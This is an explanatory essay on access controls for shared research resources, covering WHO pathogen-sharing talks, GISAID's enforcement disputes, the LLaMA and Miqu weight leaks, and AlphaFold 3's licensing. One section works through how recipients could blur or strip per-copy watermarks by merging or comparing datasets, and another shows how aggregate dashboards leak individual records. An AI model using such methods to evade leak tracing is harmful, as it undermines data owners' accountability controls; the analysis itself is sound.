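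Love's approach avoids the tracing problem, but it works only if a government is willing to keep a product off the market. A poor country that refused to authorize a vaccine during a pandemic would mostly hurt its own people. The US and Europe have far more market leverage, so his proposal would work best if rich countries imposed the duties too.

When companies have neither kind of obligation, they may pay very little. The Cali Fund, launched in 2025 under the UN biodiversity convention, relies on voluntary payments from large companies that profit from genetic data. It was supposed to raise about $1 billion a year, but by November 10, 2026, it had received $10,588, Asianet Newsable reported.

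Some supporters of registration also cite biosecurity. In February 2026 a group of scientists and civil society organizations wrote to WHO's members that a sequence may be enough to create a dangerous pathogen, because people can build some viruses from synthetic DNA. Their letter, printed in Third World Network's *WHO* (2026), called for verified identities, enforceable safety duties and logs of who used the data. Logs might deter some people and help investigators after an attack. But registration wouldn't stop a malicious scientist with a real university address, and it would add little protection against pathogens whose sequences are already in GenBank.

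### The talks in late 2026

WHO's members missed their original deadline of May 2026 and extended it by a year. After the September round, Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, reported some convergence on attaching persistent identifiers to samples and sequences to make their origins traceable. One delegate from a developing country told the Third World Network that his side couldn't accept a duty to share pathogens while developed countries opposed access contracts and early benefits, much the same position Indonesia had taken twenty years earlier.

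When the next round opened on November 2, Pakistan's representative answered the argument that companies can get sequences anyway. The representative said that "availability somewhere" isn't the same as timely, lawful and traceable access under an agreed system (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

The United States, which has left WHO, isn't taking part. It has signed separate specimen-sharing agreements with at least eleven African countries. The standard text lets the US government pass samples and data to up to ten outside partners, such as drug companies. Public Citizen warns that these partners wouldn't have to accept the benefit-sharing terms WHO's members are negotiating. WHO would have no contract with such a company, even if the country that supplied the virus had joined the new system.

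The November round ended on the 13th without a finished annex, though the Brazilian co-chair said negotiators had made significant progress. Negotiators plan three more sessions, in January, February and March 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They aim to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May.

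## How GISAID detects and punishes breaches

On March 21, 2023, GISAID suspended eleven scientists who had analyzed Chinese data bearing on the origin of COVID-19.

### The Huanan market data

In January 2020 the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) took samples from stalls and wastewater at the Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market in Wuhan, where many of the first known COVID-19 patients had worked or shopped. Three years later it uploaded some of the sequences to GISAID. Florence Débarre, an evolutionary biologist in France, came across them on March 4, 2023. Five days later she and her colleagues realized the entries included raw data, according to the timeline in *Analysis and interpretation of metagenomic data from the Huanan market* (2023).

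Raw data contain everything the sequencing machine read, including genetic material from animals. In samples that had tested positive for the virus, the scientists found traces of mammals that can catch it. This fits the theory that the outbreak began with animals on sale at the market but doesn't prove it. The records then disappeared from GISAID's site. GISAID explained in *Data availability, 21 March 2023* (2023) that records become invisible while contributors update them, and that only contributors can decide to withdraw data.

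China CDC complained to GISAID about the scientists. On March 13 GISAID emailed every user it knew had the data, and it later attached the email to the suspension notice (GISAID, 2023). It warned them that China CDC had its own paper under review, and that publishing first would be "scooping" and would break their promise to make best efforts to collaborate with the laboratory behind the data. China CDC had told GISAID that the scientists had contacted it only to announce that they would publish. GISAID invited them to send any evidence to the contrary.

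After the scientists published their report, GISAID suspended them, saying that none of them had answered its email. The scientists said they had tried to collaborate. On March 22, one of them announced on Twitter that they had sent GISAID proof of their attempts and regained access, The Hindu reported. GISAID called the restoration temporary, according to Science Chronicle (2025). The next day it said that "the review is not complete", according to Kopp and Corin of US Right to Know, a nonprofit that investigates the origin of COVID-19. No final decision has become public.

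The two groups had been in contact before the suspension. WHO arranged a call on March 12 with China CDC and some of the scientists, and invited both groups to present their analyses to its advisers two days later, according to WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* (2023). This makes China CDC's account look incomplete, although presenting to the same committee isn't collaboration.

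The clause GISAID invoked requires an effort to collaborate and doesn't mention a waiting period. GISAID read it as requiring users to let the contributor publish first, at least when they know a paper is under review. That reading protects a laboratory that shares data early, but it also lets a contributor delay someone else's analysis by declining to collaborate. The samples in this case were already three years old. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's director-general, said the data "should have been shared three years ago", according to an Atlantic article reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2023).

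The suspension cut the scientists off from the rest of the database, but it couldn't undo the breach, if there was one, because they already had the files and had published their report.

### Complaints about access decisions

Scientists had been complaining about GISAID's access decisions for at least two years. *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences* (Wadman, 2021), an article in *Science*, describes the case of Angie Hinrichs, a software developer at the University of California, Santa Cruz. In December 2020 Hinrichs applied for a data feed so that her university's genome browser could display the virus's mutations. She didn't get one, and she also lost access to two ready-made files she had been using. After that she had to download sequences 10,000 at a time from a database that held more than 700,000 by March 2021.

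A dozen scientists told Wadman about similar problems, including unexplained interruptions, angry phone calls and threatening legal letters. Many wouldn't give their names for fear of losing access. The print version, *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration* (Science, 2021), reports that many blamed a secretive culture under Peter Bogner, a former Time Warner studio executive who co-created and ran GISAID.

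In April 2023 *Science* published a longer investigation by Martin Enserink and Jon Cohen, who had spoken to more than 70 people. The South China Morning Post's *Global virus database GISAID pledges clarity on operations* summarized one of their cases. Scientists at Scripps Research in California had published a paper suggesting that the first public coronavirus genome appeared on a virology forum, although GISAID claims to have released one first. That day, a GISAID representative called Steven Meyers sent a researcher who worked with the scientists a message that included the words "I warned you". The Scripps team lost its data stream for about a week, and GISAID told the researcher that this was a technical problem.

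Some researchers suspected that Meyers was Bogner using another name, which Bogner denied. GISAID also denied retaliating against anyone. It said it had suspended people only over legitimate concerns about violations, mostly for posting GISAID data elsewhere online.

If *Science* reported it accurately, the message's timing makes a technical fault hard to believe. GISAID hasn't published the server logs that might settle the question. The fear Wadman described also makes the number of complaints hard to interpret, since scientists who depend on a database have a reason not to complain about it.

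In a statement on April 13, 2023, GISAID conceded that it had outgrown its governance, having expanded to more than 50 professionals in 18 countries and put the technical work first. It said it halted access only rarely, when it could not mitigate a breach or reach the people involved. In May it told the South China Morning Post that a fair appeals process was "a top priority".

### Losing a feed

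The next dispute was about the four data feeds that GISAID discussed in its January 2026 statement. GISAID had provided the feeds under supplementary contracts called Data Connectivity Agreements, and it published redacted letters about each one.

*Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (Bedford and Neher, 2026) identified the projects of the four unnamed users. Members of all four projects issued the response in February 2026. Trevor Bedford recognized himself as "individual four". He works on Nextstrain, a website that displays family trees of viruses. The other projects were COG-UK, a British sequencing consortium, and two dashboards for tracking variants, Outbreak.info and CoV-Spectrum.

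GISAID emphasized that all four users kept their ordinary accounts. The punishment was lighter than the 2023 suspensions but still enough to stop a dashboard. At Hinrichs's rate of 10,000 sequences per download, collecting GISAID's 17.6 million entries would take 1,760 downloads. A dashboard's operator would still need GISAID's permission to display them.

### Credentials in another laboratory

The first user, an evolutionary biologist, signed his agreement in March 2020. By elimination, his project was COG-UK. Around the start of 2025, GISAID investigated an allegation that people without GISAID accounts had data that contributors had submitted only to GISAID, so GenBank could not have been the source.

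In a letter of January 3, 2026, GISAID (2026) told him that it had traced the leak to him through data with "inimitable attributes" that it had added to his feed. The access logs also showed use of the feed from numerous locations, so GISAID shut it off without warning. He didn't ask why, but staff in a laboratory at another university said they could no longer reach the feed and referred to his username and password as "our credentials".

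The logs alone would be fairly weak evidence, because a scientist might travel or collect the data with programs running on rented servers in several countries. The other laboratory's complaint is much harder to explain innocently, since its staff could have noticed the interruption only if they had been using the feed. GISAID had also told that laboratory in July 2022 that it couldn't store GISAID data in a secure computing system at its university.

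GISAID contracts only with individuals, and COG-UK was a consortium. Its members may have thought of the feed as shared, which would explain the phrase "our credentials" but wouldn't make the sharing permissible. GISAID published its own letters about the case without a reply from the user, and did not publish the logs, the marked data or the other laboratory's messages.

In the letter, GISAID ended his agreement, about a year after the feed had stopped, and demanded that he and everyone he had given access to delete all GISAID data, including copies with cloud providers and at two universities. GISAID sent a similar demand to two people connected with the other laboratory. The access agreement bound them if they had GISAID accounts, but if they didn't, GISAID would have trouble enforcing it against them because they weren't parties to it.

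### How a marked copy identifies a leak

GISAID hasn't explained what the inimitable attributes were, but the simplest kind of marking would be to create, say, ten extra records and include a different selection of them in each recipient's copy. Each record is either present or absent, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible selections. GISAID would probably leave out the selection with none of the ten, since that copy would look unmarked, which leaves enough to distinguish 1,023 recipients. If a copy leaked, GISAID would check which of the ten records it contained and look up who received that selection.

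Each additional record doubles the number of recipients who can be told apart. Sixteen records would distinguish 65,536 people, which might cover GISAID's tens of thousands of users. Small alterations, such as spelling a town's name differently in different recipients' copies, work the same way. They would be safer than invented genomes, which scientists could mistake for real viruses.

Two recipients can blur the mark by combining their copies. In this example, 1 means that a copy contains the marked record and 0 means that it doesn't:

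| Copy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben's | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ana's and Ben's merged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Carla's | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The merged copy matches Carla's exactly, so GISAID would blame her if it assumed a single source. If it allowed for merging, it would have to suspect everyone whose marked records all appear in the leak. The leak contains seven of the records, so up to 2^7 = 128 selections would fit.

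Ana and Ben could also compare their copies and delete every record that only one of them has. This removes records 2, 3, 6 and 7 but leaves 1, 5 and 9, which are in both copies, so they can't distinguish them from real data by comparing.

More records make merging much less effective. Suppose GISAID marks copies with 100 records and flips a coin to decide whether each recipient gets each record. A record clears Carla if she received it but neither Ana nor Ben did, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The chance that none of the 100 records clears her is (7/8)^100, or about 1 in 600,000.

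A leaker could defeat the marks more easily by comparing his feed with GISAID's website and deleting whatever doesn't match. He would do this only if he suspected that his copy was marked, and GISAID's published letter now gives him reason to suspect it.

A mark also can't show who leaked the data, because a copy taken with a scientist's stolen password would contain that scientist's mark. GISAID therefore needed further evidence, such as the other laboratory's complaint, to make its case convincing.

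### A dashboard left outdated

Outbreak.info broke an agreement to update its dashboard daily. Its developer had made the agreement in October 2021, and in return GISAID prepared a package of data for him every day.

On January 27, 2025, someone complained to GISAID that the dashboard was 37 days out of date. GISAID checked its logs and found that the developer had been downloading the package throughout that period without errors. It also found that he had downloaded nothing for 46 days in late 2024. On February 12, GISAID ended the agreement and told him to delete the data.

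The developer appealed to GISAID's Compliance Board on April 10. He attributed the gaps to changes in his data pipelines and staff, so he doesn't seem to have disputed the facts. The board rejected the appeal, saying that he had never told GISAID about the problems, though he had agreed to, and had never posted a maintenance notice on the dashboard. In a May 26 letter to one of his colleagues, the board pointed out that both men still had their ordinary accounts.

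GISAID had good evidence for this breach, but the punishment seems severe. It ended the agreement 16 days after the complaint, and its letter doesn't mention any earlier warning. Nobody had accused the developer of leaking anything. GISAID could have given him a deadline to fix the dashboard and paused the daily package until he was ready, to save its resources. People who used Outbreak.info to follow variants were presumably better off with a dashboard that was sometimes late than with one that had lost its GISAID data.

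Outbreak.info was also a Scripps project, and *Science* had reported two years earlier that Scripps scientists lost their data stream after contradicting GISAID. That is a good reason for someone outside GISAID to review the decision, although it doesn't mean the logs are wrong.

### CoV-Spectrum and the 17 million sequences

The developer of CoV-Spectrum had promised to display only aggregate data, such as the number of sequences of each variant in a country. Her agreement, signed in May 2021, banned downloads and also required her to prevent anyone from obtaining data that could be used to reconstruct GISAID's records, including through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs request data automatically.

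In April 2023 GISAID rejected her request to offer an API. On December 14, 2025, it ended her agreement. It said the dashboard had been operating as an interface to a database, giving anonymous visitors the mutations and accompanying details of more than 17 million sequences. It attached examples from many countries of complete entries it had rebuilt through the interface.

Aggregate data can reveal individual records when a group is small enough. Suppose a dashboard shows only counts, and a visitor finds that a rural district contributed one sequence in a certain week. If he then filters for women and the count is still one, the patient was a woman. He can filter by age and by each mutation in the same way to learn the patient's age and the virus's mutations.

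Hiding small counts doesn't completely solve this, because readers can sometimes work them out by subtraction. If a dashboard shows 41 sequences from a district and 40 of them come from people under 80, the remaining patient must be 80 or older.

Mutations are particularly revealing because scientists record them as differences from a public reference genome, so a complete list of them is practically the genome itself. If a coronavirus differs from the reference in 100 of its 30,000 letters, anyone with a list of those 100 changes can copy the other 29,900 from the reference.

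A dashboard can hide small counts, limit the number of requests or restrict how visitors combine filters. But these measures conflict with the dashboard's purpose, because a new variant starts as a handful of sequences in one place.

The developer had said in a statement on November 12 that "at no moment has it been possible to download bulk sequencing data". GISAID called this misleading, because an access key she had made public let anyone collect the data automatically in pieces. Both claims could be narrowly true, since the dashboard may not have offered a file of genomes, but a program sending enough requests could still have assembled one.

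GISAID has the better argument about the contract, which prohibited reconstructing the database by any route, so GISAID didn't have to show that anyone had copied all of it. The evidence of actual harm is weaker, because GISAID's examples show what GISAID itself could rebuild, and it doesn't identify in its letter an outsider who did the same.

### Nextstrain and the 88 downloads

GISAID ended Nextstrain's feed on October 1, 2025, and at first didn't accuse Bedford of anything. In emails included in its *data packages made available for download* (2026), it attributed the decision to limited resources and to how few people were using the regional data packages he prepared for its website. In seven months, 79 users had downloaded them 88 times.

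In *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, Bedford and Neher (2025) replied that the packages were a byproduct. GISAID had set up the feed on January 30, 2020, so that Nextstrain could update its public family tree of the virus. The packages began that May because Nextstrain wasn't allowed to share the underlying data itself. According to Bedford and Neher's fact check, which includes GISAID's comments on their account, more than 36,000 people visited the tree in the same seven months that GISAID had counted 88 downloads.

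Their dates are persuasive because the feed began more than three months before the packages. GISAID also acknowledged in its emails that it had agreed in January 2020 to support the tree.

On October 16, after Bedford asked to keep the feed, GISAID accused him of using the data for purposes it hadn't approved, including other trees and a web service. It also brought up older incidents. In March 2020 Bedford had posted the dates and locations of samples publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. He says he misunderstood the rules because he had seen similar information in published papers, and took the data down when GISAID objected. GISAID's lawyer had also asked him how he used the data. In January 2023 Bedford promised to answer after a medical leave, but he forgot, and he apologized when GISAID reminded him in October 2025.

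GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's tree-building software itself and send Bedford the finished trees. It was willing to look into doing this for all 56 trees he said he needed, if he supplied the settings for each. On October 27 Bedford wrote that he wanted to accept. A week later he again asked for the same kind of file that GISAID gave other websites. On November 6 he and Neher wrote that the offer wasn't viable, because they changed their methods continuously and wanted to keep their analyses separate from other people's. They were still open to GISAID publishing its own trees in a separate area of Nextstrain.

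GISAID has some basis for complaining that Bedford never followed up on its offer, but the offer would have given GISAID more control over the analysis. Nextstrain's scientists would have had to ask GISAID to run any new method they wanted to try for selecting sequences. They could no longer have checked GISAID's data against their own results as they could with the full file.

This is the weakest of the four cases as a breach of contract. GISAID's first argument was about resources, and it raised unapproved uses only when Bedford objected, although it had known about some of them for years.

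### What the punishments cost

GISAID's enforcement appears to have stopped people from using the shared credentials or CoV-Spectrum's interface to get data without registering. That is what GISAID had promised laboratories that chose it because they wanted to know who could use their sequences. It is less clear how much data unregistered users had already obtained, because the first user's agreement was almost five years old when GISAID halted his feed, and the published letters don't establish when the sharing began.

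GISAID learned of two of the four problems because someone complained. It also says that it conducts regular audits with help from outside experts, and that audits have revealed irregularities. But CoV-Spectrum was a public website, and GISAID ended the agreement more than two years after refusing the API. Either the audits missed the interface for a long time or GISAID was slow to act on what it knew.

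Losing the feed mainly hurt people who followed the virus through these websites. Nextstrain's GISAID-based analyses have been frozen since October 1, 2025, and by February 2026 Bedford and Neher assumed the feed wouldn't return. They still update a separate set of trees every week from GenBank and its partner archives. Those trees have large geographic gaps, because many countries share most of their coronavirus sequences only through GISAID. GISAID's users can still study the missing sequences, but they have to do the analysis that Nextstrain used to do for everyone.

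Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* (2025) warned that a similar interruption would be devastating early in a pandemic. It accused GISAID of cutting off leading projects "without justification". If GISAID's account is accurate, that accusation is unfair in the case of the shared credentials, but the article appeared before GISAID published its letters.

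### Appeals and independent review

The Outbreak.info case shows that GISAID had an appeals process by 2025, two years after promising a fair one. Unlike many of the scientists in Wadman's article, the developer received reasons for the decision. But GISAID's own board decided the appeal, and no independent body is known to have examined the logs or checked GISAID's findings in any of the four cases.

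Nobody is publicly known to have taken these disputes to arbitration. An arbitrator could require both sides to produce evidence and could decide, for example, whether Bedford had permission for his other trees. But arbitration would be expensive for an academic trying to regain a free service, and GISAID argues that nobody is entitled to a feed. An independent reviewer with access to the logs would be cheaper and could keep users' personal information confidential.

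Other proposals would make scientists less dependent on GISAID's decisions. The Think Global Health article proposes a database run by WHO, with traceable users and guaranteed access for projects such as Nextstrain. It also recommends funding Pathoplexus, a newer database run by scientists, which is growing slowly. Malik Peiris, a virologist at the University of Hong Kong, told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that data should ideally move from GISAID to an unrestricted archive once contributors have had time to publish. GISAID replied that it had no mechanism or plan for this, and that contributors could already release their data publicly.

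## Model weights released on application: LLaMA and AlphaFold 3

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and invited researchers to apply for the weights. A week later, the weights were on the open internet. Unlike GISAID's users, people who had the files needed nothing more from Meta.

### Applying for LLaMA

LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, with files of about 14 to 130 gigabytes. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta offered access, case by case, to academics, people at government and civil society organizations, and industry research laboratories. Meta said the noncommercial license was meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

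Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter. He said Meta restricted LLaMA because people "threw vitriol at our face" the last time, according to Goldman (2024) in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*. In November 2022, Meta had released Galactica, a model for scientific writing that anyone could download. It shut down the public demo after three days because the model invented research papers and wrote offensive nonsense.

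According to the instructions in *LLaMA*, Meta's code repository for the model, an applicant requested the weights by filling in a Google form. If Meta approved the request, it emailed a signed link, a web address containing a code that authorizes the download. The applicant then pasted the link into a script that downloaded the files.

Meta didn't publish its criteria for approving LLaMA applicants. It had disclosed more about its criteria for OPT-175B, an earlier model also released on application. Meta gave priority to applicants who linked to their publications, had an email address matching a university or research laboratory, and described their planned research in detail (Meta, 2022). Staff checked each form by hand for consistency. In under three months, Meta received more than 4,500 requests and approved 668 entities in 49 countries.

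LLaMA attracted far more interest. The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta released it to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests. Even with careful vetting, it would be hard to keep the weights private at that scale, because a single leak could make them public. If each of 4,000 recipients independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files, the chance of no leak would be about 2 percent (0.999^4,000). With 668 recipients, it would be 51 percent. For a 90 percent chance of no leak among 4,000 recipients, each one's chance of leaking the files would have to be about 1 in 38,000.

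### What the recipients promised

Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* allowed only noncommercial research. It also prohibited military work, surveillance and biometric processing. Recipients could not transfer or sublicense the license.

Meta's license for LLaMA was unclear about whether recipients could pass the model on, whereas ATCC's contract and GISAID's both have explicit rules about who else may receive the material. Meta's license let recipients "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" for noncommercial research, and required any copies they distributed to carry the license and a copyright notice. Recipients could therefore argue that they were allowed to give a copy to a colleague for research. They would have a much harder time defending a public release, because they had also promised not to help anyone else use the model for a forbidden purpose.

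Any breach ended the license automatically, but the license did not require recipients to delete their copies. Disputes were to go to courts in San Mateo County, California.

The license also said that anyone who used the software agreed to its terms. Meta could have tried to rely on this clause against people who downloaded the leaked copy without applying. Its argument would have been weaker than ProCD's against Zeidenberg, because someone who got LLaMA from a stranger might never have seen Meta's terms.

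### The leak and the takedown notices

LLaMA's weights became public on March 3, 2023, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta didn't deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", and that the company still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*).

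Meta tried to contain the leak. shawwn (2023), a developer who wanted to try the model, reports that he found a working Meta download link among the leaked files and publicized it, and that Meta disabled it within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes setting up a copy on a storage service that didn't charge for downloads, and assumed that thousands of people used it.

Meta also sent websites takedown notices based on copyright, since it had no contract with most of the people posting copies. Its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which a contractor sent to GitHub on March 20, asked for the removal of one project and for action against its owner. It alleged that most of the project's forks (other users' copies) also infringed. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

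Some of the 403 pages removed after this single notice may not have contained the weights, because the notice accused GitHub of hosting the model "and/or facilitating" downloads. The notice also didn't specify which part of LLaMA was protected by copyright, and GitHub removed the pages without a court deciding whether copyright protected the weights.

Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, received a similar request. In *Legal issue(s)*, a staff member, osanseviero, posted a notice on the page in question and invited its owner and Meta to explain themselves publicly. Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive warned users against uploading the weights.

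Takedowns made the weights harder to find on well-known sites, which may have kept some companies from building on them. But takedowns couldn't remove copies from people's own computers.

### Nobody publicly punished

Meta may have been able to identify the recipient whose copy leaked. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaked package contained that person's unique identifier. Shawwn thought Meta could compare the link in the package with the links it had sent out. Neither claim comes from Meta, and a match would show only whose link someone had used, not who leaked the files.

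Meta isn't publicly known to have named, sued or otherwise punished any recipient of LLaMA, though it may have dealt with someone privately. A lawsuit over a free model would have been unattractive. The easiest sanction, refusing the person future models, became ineffective that summer, when Meta released its next model to almost everyone.

### The senators' letter

On June 6, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread and seemed to have done little to assess the risk beforehand (US Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what it had done to prevent a leak, and which takedown notices it had sent. They also asked whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers, and requested answers by June 15.

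The senators acknowledged that open models can help researchers find and fix flaws. Their examples of actual misuse after three months were modest. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had taken down a chatbot built on it after the chatbot gave false and troubling answers. Their stronger point was that Meta could no longer update or withdraw the model if someone found a worse use for it.

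Meta doesn't seem to have published answers to the questions. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told employees that week that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach". Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that LLaMA was less capable than the largest closed models and that releasing it was not an unacceptable risk. He also pointed out that an institute funded by the United Arab Emirates had since released a good model, so withholding LLaMA would have made little difference.

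### From leak to open release

On July 18, 2023, four and a half months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use, with an exception for companies that had more than 700 million monthly users. According to Fortune (2023), Meta reasoned that outside developers would find problems in the model as they worked with it.

The leak helped bring this about by showing how many people wanted the model. LeCun told Goldman that he and other executives were surprised by the demand, and that people wrote to them saying the technology could create an entire industry. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the attempt to keep the first model private "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". Executives debated the next release in weekly calls until Zuckerberg decided.

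But Meta was already leaning toward openness. According to The New York Times, LeCun had long argued that releasing code would help Meta catch up with its competitors, and Zuckerberg told him he was right some weeks before LLaMA came out. The company's lawyers and policy staff resisted, and releasing the model to approved researchers looks like a compromise. The leak ended that compromise. It also weakened the lawyers' case, since the outcome they feared had already happened and Meta had received little more than an angry letter while attracting many enthusiastic developers.

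### Mistral's "over-enthusiastic" customer

Mistral, a French AI company, had a smaller leak in January 2024. An anonymous source posted a language model called Miqu online, and users suspected it came from Mistral because it performed so well. The Decoder reported that in early tests it matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had openly released.

On January 31, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the suspicion in a post quoted by Dataconomy (2024), blaming the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". Mistral had built the model, an old one, by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that the company could start working with a few customers quickly. The leaked copy was watermarked and quantized, meaning its weights were rounded to make the file smaller.

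Mensch didn't explain the watermark. If each customer's copy had a different one, Mistral could have used it to trace the source, like the marked data in GISAID's feeds. With only a few customers, though, Mistral might have found the source just by asking.

He didn't name the customer or the employee, and he announced no lawsuit. He only suggested, on the page where the model had appeared, that the person who posted it might consider attribution. This restraint was sensible for an old model that Mistral said it had distributed "quite openly". Suing would also have meant a public fight with an early customer, and the leak was free advertising for a young company. We can't tell from this how Mistral would have responded if its best current model had leaked.

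### AlphaFold 3 and the missing code

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional shapes that proteins form together with other molecules, such as DNA or a drug. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company with the same parent company. They described it in *Nature* on May 8, 2024, without releasing the code or the weights.

Scientists could instead use a website that limited the number of daily predictions. The site also offered only a fixed list of small molecules, so a chemist couldn't test a new drug candidate on it. DeepMind had released the code for the previous version, AlphaFold 2, and thousands of laboratories had come to rely on it.

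More than a thousand people signed an open letter to *Nature* arguing that other scientists couldn't check or build on the results, and that the journal had ignored its own policy on sharing code. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, said he had asked for the code and never received it. *Nature*'s editors defended the exception, citing biosecurity among other considerations. Isomorphic's business was a more obvious reason for secrecy, because the company would lose an advantage if every drug company could run the model.

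Within days of AlphaFold 3's publication, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It put the code online on November 11, 2024, and offered the weights on request. It decided on applications at its sole discretion and aimed to reply within two or three working days. That is enough time to check that an applicant works at a university, but probably not enough to examine the proposed research in depth.

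The terms were stricter than LLaMA's about passing on the weights:

- Only noncommercial organizations, such as universities and public research institutes, could use them, and not for research on behalf of a company.
- Recipients could share the weights within their own organization but not outside it.
- Recipients could publish the model's predictions, but had to tell readers that DeepMind's terms applied to them.
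- Nobody could use the predictions to train a similar model.

The last two rules are meant to control the model's outputs as well as the model itself, much as ATCC's contract covers sequence data from its strains. Like that contract, they don't bind people who haven't agreed to them, such as a company chemist who reads a predicted structure in a journal.

As far as is publicly known, nobody has leaked AlphaFold 3's weights, and DeepMind hasn't penalized any recipient. The contract may be part of the reason, since academics who want DeepMind's next model have an incentive to comply. But far fewer people would have wanted a leaked copy than wanted LLaMA's weights. Academics could apply for the weights themselves, while drug companies would have taken a legal risk by using a stolen copy and soon had legal alternatives.

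### Training a comparable model

The AlphaFold 3 paper described the method in detail, and most of the training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures. A team with enough computing power could therefore train its own version without accepting DeepMind's terms.

| Model | Developer | First release | License |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a US company | September 2024 | Noncommercial at first, then Apache 2.0 |
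| Boltz-1 | Researchers at MIT | November 2024 | MIT |
| Boltz-2 | Researchers at MIT and partners | June 2025 | MIT |
| OpenFold3-preview | OpenFold, a consortium of universities and companies | October 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Protenix-v1 | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | Early 2026 | Apache 2.0 |

The Apache and MIT licenses both allow commercial use and redistribution. Chai-1 came out two months before academics could get AlphaFold 3's weights, and Boltz-1 came out within about a week of the weights' release.

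Chai's developers reported that their model placed a small molecule correctly in 77 percent of cases on the PoseBusters test, against 76 percent for AlphaFold 3. But FoldBench, an independent comparison published in 2025, found AlphaFold 3 ahead of the early reproductions in every major category of complex. AlphaFold 3 got about 65 percent of protein and small-molecule pairs right, while Boltz-1, the best of the others, got about 55 percent. For antibodies attached to their targets, AlphaFold 3 got 48 percent right and the best competitor got 34 percent.

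*Runs N' Poses*, another 2025 benchmark, tested the models on small molecules bound to proteins, using structures released after the models' training cutoff. AlphaFold 3 and its competitors all did much worse when a molecule bound in a way unlike anything in their training data. A high average score may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will do on a truly new drug.

The gap has since narrowed. ByteDance reported in 2026 that Protenix-v1 beat AlphaFold 3 on several benchmarks, with a similar model size and training data from the same period. This is the developer's own claim, but others can check it because the weights are public. Boltz-2 also estimates how tightly a drug binds to a protein, which AlphaFold 3 doesn't do.

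The restrictions on AlphaFold 3 therefore kept Isomorphic ahead in accuracy on the hardest problems for perhaps a year or two. A drug company choosing between the models in late 2024 could legally use Boltz-1 but not AlphaFold 3, so a difference of ten percentage points hardly mattered. In February 2026 Isomorphic described a more accurate successor but published neither its weights nor enough detail for others to copy the method easily, which protects the model better than a contract with thousands of academics would.

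Developers also worked to reproduce LLaMA. Meta said it had trained the model on public data, and RedPajama, a project run by the company Together, recreated the dataset so that anyone could train an open equivalent, VentureBeat reported. Even without the leak, developers would probably have had a similar model within months.

### Vetting the users of biological models

Most of AlphaFold 3's restrictions protect a business, but some biosecurity researchers want access controls because a few biological models could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 biological AI tools in 2025 and placed 13 in their highest category of concern. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so requiring applications for them now would be too late.

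IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit in Geneva, already vets applicants and decides who may see the sensitive data and code from a Microsoft study. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins in ways that the screening software used by DNA suppliers sometimes missed. The researchers helped the suppliers improve the software before publishing, then gave the sensitive material to IBBIS.

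Applicants give IBBIS their identity, their affiliation and the purpose of their request. Biosecurity experts review these, and approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers, with stricter rules for more hazardous tiers, and can loosen the rules if the danger passes. This process is closer to a biosecurity check than anything Meta did, because the reviewers consider whether the applicant needs the material. But IBBIS deals with a small number of specialists, and giving 100,000 applicants the same attention would be much harder.

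The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit that also works on biological threats, has proposed managed access for biological AI tools in general. Developers would judge how much harm a tool could do and examine its users accordingly. Most tools would need no checks, but for a risky one, developers could verify each applicant's identity, that they belong to a legitimate institution, and that they have a plausible use for the tool.

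These checks would probably have stopped someone like Larry Wayne Harris, who had no research position. They would be less effective against a qualified scientist with bad intentions, and they couldn't stop an approved applicant from copying the weights. Developers could prevent copying by running the model on their own servers, as the senators suggested to Meta, and could also record what people ask it to do. But researchers then couldn't retrain the model or look inside it as freely, and companies might refuse to send confidential designs to the developer's servers.

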